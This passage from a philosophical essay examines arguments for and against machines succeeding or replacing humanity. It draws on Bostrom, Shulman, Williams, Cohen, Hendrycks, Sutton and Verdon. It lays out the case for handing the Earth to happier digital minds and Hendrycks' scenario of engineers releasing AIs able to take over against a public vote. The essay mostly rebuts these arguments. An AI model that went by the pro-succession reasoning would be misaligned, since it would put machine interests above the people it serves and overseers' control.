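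Parents owe a child care, a decent start and room to lead its own life, but they don't owe it other people's lives. Sutton was right that no good parent wants a button that turns off a naughty child, but a good parent may restrain a violent one, and will call the police if a grown son attacks the neighbours. Humanity also has some two billion children already, and adopting machines as its children wouldn't mean agreeing that they may disinherit the human ones.

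Most parents hope their children will outlive them, because they will die of old age whatever the children do and would hate to bury a son or daughter. Being displaced is different, as when a grandson locks his grandmother out of her flat instead of inheriting it when she dies. Comparing machine successors to children therefore works best if the machines remain after humanity has died out from causes other than the machines.

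Moravec didn't much want to be the machines' parent, and he presented uploading as his answer to the "annoying certainty" that they would overtake us. *After Life* describes the alternative as eternity spent "staring stupidly" at machines while they explain their discoveries in baby talk. Genetic engineering wouldn't help, because a superhuman made of protein would be only "a second-rate kind of robot".

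Yet he also argued that in the end it makes no difference whether machines carry on our heritage alone or with uploaded people among them, because competition would reshape both until nobody could tell the results apart. Even if he was right about the distant future, that wouldn't make the route unimportant. It matters a great deal how people alive today live and die, even though they will all be dead in 150 years or so, barring something like Moravec's surgeon.

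### Successors for a dying humanity

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) consider a slow catastrophe, such as runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses, that people can see coming but cannot stop. They think consciousness and rationality give humans intrinsic value. If no other such life exists in the universe, human extinction could come close to ending value itself. They conclude that when people can't save all of this value, they should try to save some of it by building successors.

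Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that engineers could copy a brain directly. They propose humanoid robots that would each study one person and learn that person's memories, character, voice and tastes. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), in which a mother plans for a robot, Klara, to replace her sick daughter, Josie. Other robots could be based on average human psychology. All of them would be strongly inclined to treat others well, because their makers would filter out the antisocial parts of human character.

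They admit that such robots might not be conscious, but think that even then their value would be somewhere between a tool's and a person's. The robots could behave kindly and pursue knowledge. They might even restart life from chemicals and steer evolution back towards something like us.

The last of these is the best reason to build them, since Lavazza and Vilaça themselves hold that value comes mainly from conscious life. Kind behaviour matters much less if there is nobody to be kind to. The robots would also be imitations, like Moravec's wearable computer, so Josie would not survive as one. Ishiguro seems to have had doubts as well. In the novel Josie recovers, and Klara later decides that what was special about Josie was in the people who loved her, and that no robot could have copied it.

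There would also be too few robots for everyone to have a successor. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether the places should go to artists, old people with rich memories or moral heroes, and whether a society made up only of gentle robots like Klara would work. They suggest that people could vote to let a machine-learning system choose, which they hope would be less biased than a committee. But somebody would still have to set the system's criteria, and most of the disagreement would be about those criteria.

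The proposal is reasonable as a plan for an emergency, but it doesn't support causing one. Lavazza and Vilaça say that people should make every effort to avoid extinction, and planning for a successor in case it happens doesn't imply that it should happen.

### Defences of human nature

A list of memories and good qualities for engineers to transfer may leave out whatever gives humans their special standing. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama called this Factor X, meaning what remains when you ignore a person's class, skin colour, looks and talents. He thought it was the whole of human nature, including reason, language and emotion, rather than any single ability, and that equal rights depend on everyone having it. If technology gave some people a different nature, they might claim greater rights, and others might lose theirs. *In Defense of Posthuman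 Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes his warning that denying the special status of humans leads "down a very perilous path".

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas examined the relation between a designer and the person designed, using the case of parents who choose their child's genes. All parents shape their children, but a teenager can challenge and reject her upbringing in a way that she can't reject genes chosen for her. Habermas feared that she might not see herself as the author of her own life, or as the equal of the people who designed her. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can assume that the child would have agreed.

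His argument is awkward for people who think of machines as children. Engineers choose a machine's aims as well as its abilities, so a successor that thanked its makers and shared all their values might do so only because they designed it to.

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI, as Newsweek reported in *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (November 2026). In Catholic teaching, people have dignity because God made them in his image. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note on AI from January 2025, concludes from this that a person's worth doesn't depend on skills or achievements. In October 2026 Leo told a group of AI scientists that giving machines rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in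 guiding AI's development*.

This defence doesn't require anyone to find Factor X in human biology, but it will persuade only people who accept its religious premise. But many atheists also believe that a person with dementia matters as much as a physicist. If they are right, greater intelligence alone doesn't entitle a machine to take our place.

### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom answers that "dignity" can mean either moral status, which is a right to basic respect, or excellence of character, and he thinks that posthumans could have both. Moral status can be given to more people without taking it from anyone, as happened when Western societies extended it to men without property, to women and to people who weren't white. He would extend it to anyone who needs it, "flesh or silicon".

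Bostrom also rejects the idea that changing human nature must degrade people. Leon Kass, who defended mortality, cited Huxley's *Brave New World* and predicted that technical mastery over our nature would turn man into "a contented cow". Bostrom replies that Huxley's world controllers deliberately make most people stupider, which is the opposite of enhancement.

He replies to Habermas that children have no say in the genes they get by chance either, and that good health and intelligence usually give people more choices. In the 1970s, critics wrongly predicted that children would suffer psychologically from learning that they were conceived through IVF. The comparison is fair but limited, because parents who use IVF don't normally choose their child's talents, which is the choice that worried Habermas.

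Bostrom argues that we might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer. We read, drive cars, live three times as long as people did in the Pleistocene and know the age of the universe, yet we haven't lost our dignity. But that history includes replacement as well as transformation. Some hunter-gatherers took up farming, and farmers drove others off their land. Few people think that driving them out was fine because the farmers also had dignity.

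Bostrom's reply to Fukuyama's political fear is reassuring only for modest changes. He notes that the tallest 90% of people could, in principle, gang up and kill the shortest 10%, but laws and institutions prevent this. A superintelligent machine might be able to ignore those institutions. Bostrom recognized this and wrote that anyone who wants to launch such a machine should have to make a strong case that doing so is safer than the alternative. His essay defends people who want to change themselves or their children, but it doesn't justify replacing everyone else.

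### Vallor on the word "superhuman"

The philosopher Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh distrusts visions of machine succession, but she does not believe in a fixed human nature. She takes the idea of autofabrication, "the task of making ourselves", from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, according to Graeff's (2025) review of her book *The AI Mirror*. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror* adds that Vallor regards technology as a natural part of this task. She therefore does not object to people merely because they want to change.

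In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) objects to how people describe the machines. She recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. Calling such a system "superhuman" treats a human being as a device for completing tasks. Once people accept that description, a machine that completes more tasks looks like an improved human. But a machine can outperform people at a task, as a crane does at lifting, without being a suitable successor to them.

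Vallor claims that "an AI tool is dark inside" with more confidence than the present science of consciousness allows. AI systems can also do much more than they could in 2024. But her point about the label doesn't depend on how many tasks they can do, and if a future machine did have feelings and a conscience, she would at least have named the right things to look for.

People are always remaking themselves, so one might ask why they shouldn't remake themselves as machines. Lee (2025) reports in Critical Inquiry that Vallor sees many AI systems as backward-looking, because they project patterns from the past that people may mistake for a picture of what humans could become. On her view, a machine that took over would end this remaking rather than continue it, unless the people themselves went along.

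### From a hearing implant to an unrelated machine

A series of cases shows how far these writers disagree, although none of them considered all the cases and some of their positions must be inferred.

One argument begins with a deaf woman who receives an implant that sends electrical signals to her auditory nerve. Nobody thinks she has become less human. In the next case, a couple edits an embryo's genes to give their child a better memory. Fukuyama and Habermas object to what the parents did, but the child would still have the same rights as any other, and the Catholic Church would certainly agree that it does.

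Someone who believes in body identity must think that the patient of Moravec's surgeon dies during the operation, though it would be hard to say at which layer. Habermas's argument hardly applies, since the patient is an adult who has chosen the change. Vallor could accept the operation as another act of self-making, provided that somebody is still there to feel and reflect at the end.

Moravec thinks that a patient survives if a machine scans them, destroys their body and builds a copy. On the body view, the machine kills the patient. Parfit thinks that being copied this way is about as good as surviving, whatever we call it.

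A robot that has only learned to imitate the patient is a much bigger step, because it may contain none of the patient's thinking and may not be anyone at all. Lavazza and Vilaça would still welcome it as an heir if humanity were dying, while Vallor would call it a mirror.

A more distant case is a machine that engineers build from scratch and bring up among people, like Danaher's artificial offspring. It wouldn't continue any person's life, but it could belong to a human tradition, as a foreign pupil can. Faggella's successor would also start this way, but would then become as different from us as it could.

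The last case in the series is a machine from another star that has never heard of us. Bostrom would grant it dignity if it had the right kind of mind, which shows that a being can have dignity without being one of us. It could deserve our full respect, but that wouldn't require us to hand over the Earth.

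## Whether preferring humanity is a prejudice

One utilitarian argument is that machines could gain a claim to the Earth by being much happier than people. If happiness counts the same wherever it occurs, keeping the planet for ourselves starts to look selfish, and Larry Page's charge that Elon Musk was a speciesist seems fair.

The argument goes like this:

1. A given amount of wellbeing matters equally, whoever has it.
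2. The best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing.
3. Machines could get far more wellbeing than humans out of the same resources.
4. So the best outcome is one in which machines have the resources.

The first premise adopts what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe, which gives no extra weight to oneself, one's group or one's species. Together, the first two premises make up total utilitarianism. The conclusion is only about which world is best. It justifies handing over the Earth only if people also ought to bring about the best world they can, even when doing so harms them, and many philosophers reject that.

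Gentler ways of ranking outcomes by welfare do little to avoid this conclusion. Hong (2024) argues that every existing theory that ranks outcomes by welfare alone would give everything to the AI, if people ought to produce the best outcome. Hong had to devise a new theory, Group Prioritarianism, to justify leaving some resources for humanity.

### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

The third premise began as an objection to utilitarianism. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", creatures that gain enormously more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. If a monster enjoys your dinner a thousand times more than you do, a utilitarian apparently has to tell you to give it your dinner, then everything else you own, and finally your life. Nozick thought this was unacceptable. Parfit answered that it is hard to imagine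 a life millions of times better than the best human life. But he pointed out that a huge number of ordinary lives would have a similar effect, and the number of possible lives has no obvious limit.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineers could one day build such creatures. They consider the name "monster" offensive and instead call them super-beneficiaries, beings that are superhumanly efficient at getting wellbeing from resources. They list nine ways a digital mind might become one.

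Some of these are fairly mundane, such as fast copying and low running costs. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life. A mind on fast hardware might also live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

Others concern how good each moment feels. Evolution gave animals pleasure and pain because these helped them to reproduce, and an animal can lose its chances of reproducing much faster than it can improve them. A few moments in a fire may end those chances, while no single meal matters nearly as much. This may be why the worst pains are stronger than the best pleasures. Engineers could build minds without this imbalance. Their pleasures could be as intense as our worst pains and not fade with repetition.

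Shulman and Bostrom's case rests on more than pleasure. If wellbeing means getting what you want, engineers could build a mind whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist, and satisfying it would take almost no resources. If wellbeing also includes friendship, knowledge and virtue, machines might have more of those too. They also think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of roughly human size were the most efficient.

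The mind that wants fourteen stars counts more against that theory of wellbeing than in favor of building one. Hardly anyone would give up a city so that a billion such minds could get what they want. But a critic who rejects this example still has to answer the many others on the list.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* makes the more basic objection that a super-beneficiary is by definition an individual that gets a great deal out of resources, whereas fast copying only makes digital minds numerous. A crowd of moderately happy minds is more like a populous neighbouring country than a utility monster. People don't usually think that a big country may take over a small one on the grounds that more people would then enjoy the land.

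One way to avoid the problem is to never create super-beneficiaries. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people", and on that view nobody has a duty to bring a billion blissful machines into existence. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of this view also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of people who aren't born yet. The view also doesn't help once the machines exist, because a simple utilitarian would then transfer everything to them and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful".

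### Dividing the resources

Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend this. They compare three policies. Under policy A, humans get all the resources, and under policy B the super-beneficiaries do. Under policy C, the super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B, because only a ten-thousandth of the resources goes to less efficient minds. They suggest that for an ordinary human, C may be at least 90% as desirable as A, because they expect digital minds to make the world very rich. If total wealth grew to a million times today's, 0.01% of it would still be a hundred times today's wealth, and most people would struggle to find a use for the rest.

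Now suppose neither side knows who will win. If a coin toss decided between A and B, each side would get about half of what it wants on average. Policy C gives one side 90% and the other 99.99%, so both should prefer it to the toss.

A strict utilitarian, however, counts wellbeing rather than percentages. If the universe could hold 10³⁰ happy lives, reserving the human share would mean giving up about 10²⁶ of them. Utilitarians who were certain of their theory and powerful enough to take everything would therefore do so. Policy C suits utilitarians who have doubts or need other people's cooperation, and Shulman and Bostrom defend it as a hedge against moral error and a way to avoid conflict.

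From a human perspective, the 90% figure is a guess that measures people's future mainly by what they own. They could be a hundred times richer and still have no say in anything. Democracy wouldn't protect them, because digital minds would soon be the great majority of voters. A basic income wouldn't either if officials spent the money where it did the most good, because they would fund another year of a digital mind's life before another day of a human's.

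Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider limits on copying. They argue that any country would restrict births if people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, so limiting machine copying need not be unfair. They also suggest designing the machines to support the arrangement. They note that people already protect minorities that are expensive to look after, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. Designing machines this way raises Habermas's worry about choosing another being's aims before it exists, which Shulman and Bostrom leave partly unresolved.

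They are uneasy about simply privileging humans. They ask whether it would be like believing in the supremacy of one race.

### Williams on "the human prejudice"

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that preferring humanity is not a prejudice. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he agreed that human beings have no cosmic importance, but he thought that happiness, suffering and intelligence have none either. In his view, people who feel insignificant beside the galaxies imagine that humanity has failed a cosmic test that doesn't exist. That leaves our own point of view, from which "human beings are more important to us", and he found this hardly surprising.

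Utilitarians can stop appealing to the universe's point of view and ask people to extend the sympathy they already have. Some of them use the model of an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams replied that anyone who really did so, even for a few seconds, would find it an unendurable nightmare and would want to annihilate the planet. This is not quite fair, since a health minister can count other people's suffering without feeling it all. He argued more convincingly that sympathy, including sympathy for animals, is itself part of human life, so people can extend it without pretending to judge from no particular point of view.

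A white supremacist could borrow Williams's main argument and claim that white people matter more "to us". Williams replied that racists have rarely relied on that claim alone. When challenged, they made false claims about other people's intelligence or character. Someone who says that human beings are trapped in a burning building doesn't need to add any such claim to give a reason for rescuing them. Williams admitted that the preference for humans might still be a very deep prejudice.

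He also noticed that the victims of racism can answer back and demand reasons. Animals can't, so the only question people face about animals is how to treat them. This reply doesn't apply to machines, because a language model can already ask for reasons and argue about them, whether or not it feels anything.

Williams imagines a similar case at the end of the essay, where wise and benevolent aliens arrive on Earth. They have long experience of running peaceful societies and offer to run ours, which will require removing some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate on principle and others resist in the name of humanity. Williams then supposes that the aliens study our history and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. People who have promised to set aside every human bias can't rule out that their reluctance to die is another one. Williams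 thinks the only question left to ask them is "Which side are you on?"

*A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams against Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for his work on animals. Savulescu had complained that Williams underestimated how similar preferring humanity is to racism and ignored how arbitrary it is to belong to one species rather than another. The complaint has some force. A racist who gave up false claims about race and spoke only of loyalty would still be a racist, so loyalty can't make a preference acceptable.

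What people do out of loyalty matters more. Racists took other people's land, labour and votes. A woman who refuses to die so that happier beings can have her house takes nothing from them, especially if nobody has built them yet. A family's refusal to give up its home to a larger, happier family doesn't mean it thinks itself superior. But loyalty would be a very poor excuse for enslaving conscious machines or deleting them for fun, and the comparison with racism would be fair in those cases.

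People can resist being replaced by machines and still grant them equal moral status. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Your neighbour's children have the same moral status as yours, but you may still feed your own first. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that such partiality may not favour humans as a species. If you owe more to those who share your life, you might owe more to an AI system you work with every day than to a distant human stranger.

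### Cohen on keeping what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a different reason to keep humanity. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defended "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it.

Suppose a museum could melt down a fine bronze statue and use the metal to make a slightly better one. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) quotes a passage in which Cohen argues that anyone who happily did this would be treating the statue as a mere vessel for beauty. On this view, we should care about the statue itself, not just the amount of beauty in the world, and a total utilitarian makes the same mistake about people by treating them as vessels for wellbeing. Cohen therefore rejects the second premise of the impartial argument.

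Things can also be worth keeping because of their relation to us. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, give the example of a family with an old, arthritic dog, Jessie. A friend offers them a puppy that would be cuter and play more with the children. Even if the puppy would make a better pet, putting Jessie down to make room for it would show that the family had never valued her properly.

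Cohen's view gives people a reason to keep a culture without claiming that it is the best one. If a machine composer offered the singers of a mountain valley better songs on condition that the old ones disappear, the singers could agree that the new songs are better and still refuse. They wouldn't have to keep their tradition unchanged, either. Cohen wanted his own college, All Souls, to keep its identity, but not to stay exactly as it was. Pugh and colleagues take this to allow plumbing and electricity, but not an incongruous glass tower in the middle of the main quad. By the same standard, the singers could add verses while conserving their tradition, but they couldn't conserve it by letting a company replace the whole repertoire.

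Cohen also applied the idea to human beings. He thought we should preserve them because they have a certain kind of value and because "they are us". He wouldn't even have wanted genetic engineers to eliminate envy, partly because our faults are part of who we are. This avoids a difficulty for Fukuyama and other defenders of human nature, who have to explain what is so special about the results of blind evolution. On Cohen's view, if we had evolved differently, we would have had reason to preserve that other nature instead.

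A species is less like a statue than this suggests, because all its present members will die anyway. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2020) discusses the view that people should sustain humanity because humanity itself is valuable, not because this would maximise the number of happy lives. *'Humanity'* describes one of Frick's examples, in which each generation starts from scratch and doesn't know that earlier ones existed. The species survives, but much of what we mean by "humanity" has gone. On that view, a human reserve with 0.01% of the universe would preserve what matters only if the people in it could hand on their languages, customs and memories.

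Nebel raises several problems for Cohen's principle. Nobody minds swapping a pleasant sensation for a slightly better one, and nobody has a duty to preserve every sandcastle. It also favours whatever exists now. If machines had already replaced us, and restoring humanity from records would harm them, the principle would favour protecting the machines.

Nebel prefers to conserve only things whose lives can go well or badly. That protects people and conscious machines, but it doesn't obviously protect songs or a species. In one version, from Scheffler, we have reason to preserve valuable things because we value them. The AI researcher at the New York symposium who didn't mind if no humans survived might then have no such reason to save humanity, although most people would.

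As Pugh and colleagues explain, Cohen accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh his bias, though people should still regret what they had lost. He didn't say how large the gain must be, and super-beneficiaries are supposed to offer gains in the millionfold range. His argument is a good answer to anyone who would replace humanity for a modest improvement, but someone who accepts the largest estimates can reply that those gains are large enough. Cohen also held that justice always overrides the bias. At present that would help humanity, because killing eight billion unwilling people would be about as unjust as anything could be.

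### Hendrycks on utilitarians at AI companies

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that impartiality has become dangerous because so many people who build AI believe in it. He thinks utilitarians are a greater threat than accelerationists because, by the estimates he cites, they are more common in the industry, and because their theory sounds kind, so they can argue for it openly.

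Hendrycks is unimpressed by the offer of 0.01%, which he reads as giving AIs the cosmos and humans "a terrarium". He thinks the split shows which side utilitarians would choose if they couldn't have both. He imagines the public voting to limit AI's power and keep humans in control. Utilitarian engineers might then release AIs capable of taking over, because they think the vote would prevent a far better future. He wants governments to keep such people from guiding the technology.

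Hendrycks's evidence about what these people believe is weaker than his case against the theory. He relies heavily on links between AI companies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with limited time and money. The links include a shared house and two marriages among people connected with Anthropic. These show who knows whom, but not what anyone would do in a crisis, and Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction. His reading of the split is also rather harsh, since Shulman and Bostrom want the human population to flourish greatly. But he is right that a pure utilitarian would have no reason to honour the arrangement once it stopped being useful.

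### Eigenism

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes an alternative in which people care about others according to how closely they are connected. An Eigenist judges an outcome by adding up everyone's wellbeing, after multiplying each person's by a weight:

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + …

Here w is how well a being's life is going. The weight c is that being's connectedness to you, roughly the share of your memories, values and relationships that it carries. The weights of all existing beings add up to 1. The formula would be utilitarian if all the weights were equal, and egoist if your own weight were 1 and everyone else's 0.

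Hendrycks estimates the weights for a typical person, partly from informed guesses about time spent together. The person's own weight is 0.577, an only child's is 0.085, each parent's is 0.026, and a stranger's from the same culture is less than a hundred-billionth.

Suppose everyone alive has a wellbeing of 10. Since the weights add up to 1, S is also 10. Then suppose machines replace everybody. They have learned from human writing, so assume that together they carry 0.7% of your pattern, about as much as Hendrycks gives all human strangers combined. If each machine has a wellbeing of 1,000, S falls to 0.007 × 1,000, or 7. An Eigenist would refuse the replacement, even though the machines would be a hundred times happier than people.

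But if each machine had a wellbeing of 10,000, S would be 70, and the Eigenist would have to accept. Hendrycks does show that increasing the number of machines can't produce this result by itself. Similar machines share the credit for what they have in common, so adding more of them soon makes hardly any difference. This blocks what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller and very happy one. But the formula doesn't limit how happy each machine can be. Hendrycks argues that the mayor of Chicago shouldn't sell the city's parks to feed a utility monster, because the monster has no connection to the city. This argument works only if the connection is close to zero, which may not be true of machines that grew out of human culture.

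Hendrycks's weights also have consequences that few people would call common sense. A family dog counts for 0.0038 and all 7.8 billion foreign strangers together count for 0.0049, so the dog matters about three-quarters as much as they do. An only child counts for roughly twelve times as much as all those strangers together. Hendrycks presents the figures as illustrations and adds that people have further reasons not to harm strangers, because everyone benefits when people restrain themselves. Even so, a parent who let billions die to save one child would horrify most other parents.

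Effective altruists have objected that people tend to feel closer to others of their own sex, race or nation, so Eigenism could justify the prejudices it is supposed to avoid. Hendrycks replies that characteristics as widespread as race add a negligible amount to the weight a person gets. Culture adds more, since a stranger from your own culture gets about twelve times the weight of one from a foreign culture.

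Eigenism does not favour humans as such either. Hendrycks gives a conscious AI companion that has shared your life for years a weight of 0.070, more than the combined weight of both your parents. He welcomes this because he hopes that such an AI would care about you in return and protect you as part of itself. Someone who wants to defend humanity as a whole may find this less reassuring.

### Replies from effective altruists

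Effective altruists have also defended impartiality itself by pointing out that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute a theory. An impartial utilitarian would have told slave owners to free their slaves, and the owners would have strongly disliked that conclusion. People who reject impartiality because it threatens the position of humans may be making the same mistake.

This is a fair warning, since humans are hardly neutral judges of whether humans should survive. But philosophers have to test moral theories against something, and they usually use particular cases. The abolitionists also relied on a strong conviction that owning a person was monstrous. The conviction that killing everybody would be monstrous seems at least as secure as the premise that only the sum of wellbeing matters.

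Another reply is that effective altruists worry about human extinction almost obsessively, and that a utilitarian has good reasons to. Like Yudkowsky, effective altruists don't expect an AI with the wrong goals to produce much of value, so even someone who wants blissful successors has to get the AI's goals right. Many people in the movement aren't strict utilitarians anyway.

Some people have argued on utilitarian grounds for speeding AI up, since AI could create an enormous new population and each year of delay postpones it. Others answer that a mistake would probably be permanent. Utilitarians usually consider futures lasting millions of years. If a ten-year delay raised the chance of a good future by two percentage points, it would be worthwhile for any future longer than 500 years, because 2% of 500 years is ten years.

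Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, also conclude that reducing the risk of extinction is good on balance, though they grant that a future with humanity could turn out worse than one without it. Most of these reasons depend on the facts, however. They give a utilitarian grounds to prevent a bad or premature succession, but if the machines were certain to be happy and well-meaning, a strict utilitarian would have few objections left to being succeeded by them, which troubles Hendrycks.

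### If machines have no experiences

If wellbeing consists of experiences and machines have none, the impartial argument fails. Replacing people with machines would then leave a world without wellbeing, which Bostrom compares to a Disneyland with no children. A utilitarian would count that among the worst outcomes imaginable. Preferring humans would be no more a prejudice than preferring people to lawnmowers. An Eigenist would agree, because Hendrycks gives the AI companion a weight of zero instead of 0.070 if it isn't sentient.

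The answer is less clear under other theories of wellbeing. Shulman and Bostrom note that a machine could have preferences, in the sense of goals that explain its behaviour, without being conscious. Someone who thinks that only satisfying preferences matters might have to accommodate unconscious machines, even if their goals were arbitrary. Most people would probably reject the theory rather than accept this. Followers of Cohen could value an unconscious machine as they value a cathedral, but they wouldn't destroy an existing community to create one.

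Nobody knows whether machines will be conscious, but that uncertainty may not stop a strict utilitarian from replacing humanity with them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the machines are conscious, and if they are, they will have a thousand times as much wellbeing as the humans they replace. Their expected wellbeing is then ten times that of the humans, so someone who only maximises expected total wellbeing would replace humanity with machines that are 99% likely to feel nothing.

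But possible suffering affects the same calculation just as much. If the machines were as likely to be miserable as happy, and as intensely, the expected gain would disappear. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting. People who stay in charge can keep studying consciousness and hand over later if the evidence is good, but if they hand over to machines that aren't conscious, no one will be left who can care about the mistake.

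## Whether progress or evolution can justify replacing humanity

Some advocates of machine successors argue from the history of the universe, or of life on Earth, rather than by adding up happiness. They say that machines come next and that people should therefore welcome them. In 1740 the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be without explaining the step. Sutton and Verdon make the same move. Faggella mostly avoids it, but his argument has other problems.

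### Sutton's stages of the universe

Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people should step aside from being human and "take the point of view of the universe". Sidgwick meant by this phrase that everyone's wellbeing counts equally, but Sutton uses it to mean looking at the biggest changes in cosmic history. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Dust became stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life.
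2. Living things are replicators, which means that they can copy themselves without understanding how they work.
3. People are now designing intelligent machines, which will design further machines, so design will take over from replication.
4. This is one of the great transitions in the history of the universe.
5. So people should be proud of it and should not resist it.

The first four steps describe what has happened or what may happen. The last is about how people should respond, and none of the earlier steps shows that the change is good. Sutton goes from description to recommendation in a single sentence of *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, where he writes that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, "in which case" people should embrace it with courage and pride.

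Great transitions can be terrible for those who live through them. More than two billion years ago, microbes began filling the air with oxygen. Humans could not exist without that change, but oxygen was poisonous to many of the organisms alive then. The earlier stages in Sutton's account didn't remove what came before them. Stars and planets still exist, and life depends on both. If that pattern held, designed beings would live alongside people.

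Today's AI doesn't fit Sutton's idea of design very well either. Engineers design the training process, then have to study the finished network to find out how it works. They can copy a model in minutes without understanding it, so by his definition it is rather like a replicator. He expects future AI to learn more from its own experience than from human data, but that wouldn't make it easier to understand.

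Sutton also has a more human reason for pride. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and working out what intelligence is would be a triumph for science. This is true, but it doesn't justify replacing people. Doctors were also right to be proud of working out how the heart pumps blood, and that discovery gave them no reason to replace their patients with machines.

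Sutton told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them. If so, the history of the universe hasn't made the choice for us. Patel replied that calling AIs family wouldn't help much, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over governments or atom bombs anyway. He is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". Patel pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that a Russian fed up with the tsar would still have been wise to ask what kind of change was being offered.

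### Verdon's appeal to thermodynamics

Verdon's argument comes from physics and needs two terms. Free energy is energy that can do useful work, such as the energy in petrol. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless, as it has once the petrol has burned and warmed the air. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he argues:

1. Physics favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy and turn it into entropy.
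2. Life does this well, intelligence helps life to do it better, and markets do it on a larger scale.
3. Intelligence that doesn't depend on biology could go further, since most free energy lies far from the Earth.
4. So the universe favours bigger and smarter civilisations, whatever they are made of.
5. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up.

The first premise comes from the physicist Jeremy England. According to *Fuel Cuts, Part 2*, an essay from PPEH, an environmental humanities programme at the University of Pennsylvania, England built on the work of the Nobel laureate Ilya Prigogine. Prigogine argued that when a source of energy pushes particles far from equilibrium, they tend to organise themselves into complex structures that spread the energy faster. England proposed that life began this way.

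*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique of Verdon's physics, argues that he stretches this idea much too far. England's equations apply to a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings while something outside drives it, as sunlight drives the Earth. They don't apply to the universe as a whole, because it has no surroundings. England himself warned that the likeliest result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet".

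Black holes also produce far more entropy than life does, so if the universe had a will of the kind Verdon describes, they would apparently fulfil it better than life would. In the critique's example, a civilisation uses all the energy in the Milky Way and then prevents two small black holes from merging, to save an inhabited system nearby. That one rescue would prevent, by the critique's estimate, as much entropy as the civilisation produces in three trillion years.

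Better physics wouldn't fix the last step, though. A reader of Verdon's notes imagined a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines because the universe wills that her nutrients feed younger living things. For most of history, nature also killed a large share of children before they grew up, and people were right to fight it. The reader also argued that the universe's preference can't be very strong if people can choose whether to follow it, unlike gravity, which no one falling out of a plane can choose to disobey.

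Verdon makes the last step of his argument look smaller by changing his terms. He first says that life turns free energy into entropy. When he gets to the will of the universe, he says that civilisations turn free energy into "utility", which sounds worth having. But a heater in an empty house also turns free energy into entropy, and it does nobody any good. The critique compares judging civilisations by the energy they convert to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write, when the lines are a drawback and what matters is what the program does.

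He also argues that if every species among our ancestors had feared "evolutionary forks from itself", we would never have existed. That may be so, but a woman whose grandparents met as refugees can be glad to exist without approving of the war that displaced them. Accepting a fork also doesn't mean accepting the end of the older branch, because one population can give rise to a new species while the rest carry on as before.

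Verdon compares putting humans first to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. But that belief was a factual mistake, and a father who puts his daughter first isn't making one. Verdon's best point is probably about variety. He cites the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members, and concludes that central planners do harm when they suppress experiments. But if variety is so valuable, it is odd to be indifferent to losing biological minds, the only kind known to have built a civilisation.

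### Faggella's horseshoe crabs

Faggella compares humans with horseshoe crabs, armoured sea creatures whose relatives were already living more than 400 million years ago. His reasoning seems to be:

1. A human life contains more of value than a horseshoe crab's.
2. So it is good that evolution didn't stop at creatures like the crab.
3. AI could surpass humans as far as humans surpass crabs.
4. So it would be good if evolution didn't stop at humans.
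5. So people should build such an AI and let it take over.

Faggella starts from a value judgement, so he does not derive an "ought" from biology alone. Most people would accept that judgement. His argument also does not depend on evolution being a ladder from lower to higher species, which it isn't. Humans did not descend from horseshoe crabs, and the crabs have been evolving for as long as we have.

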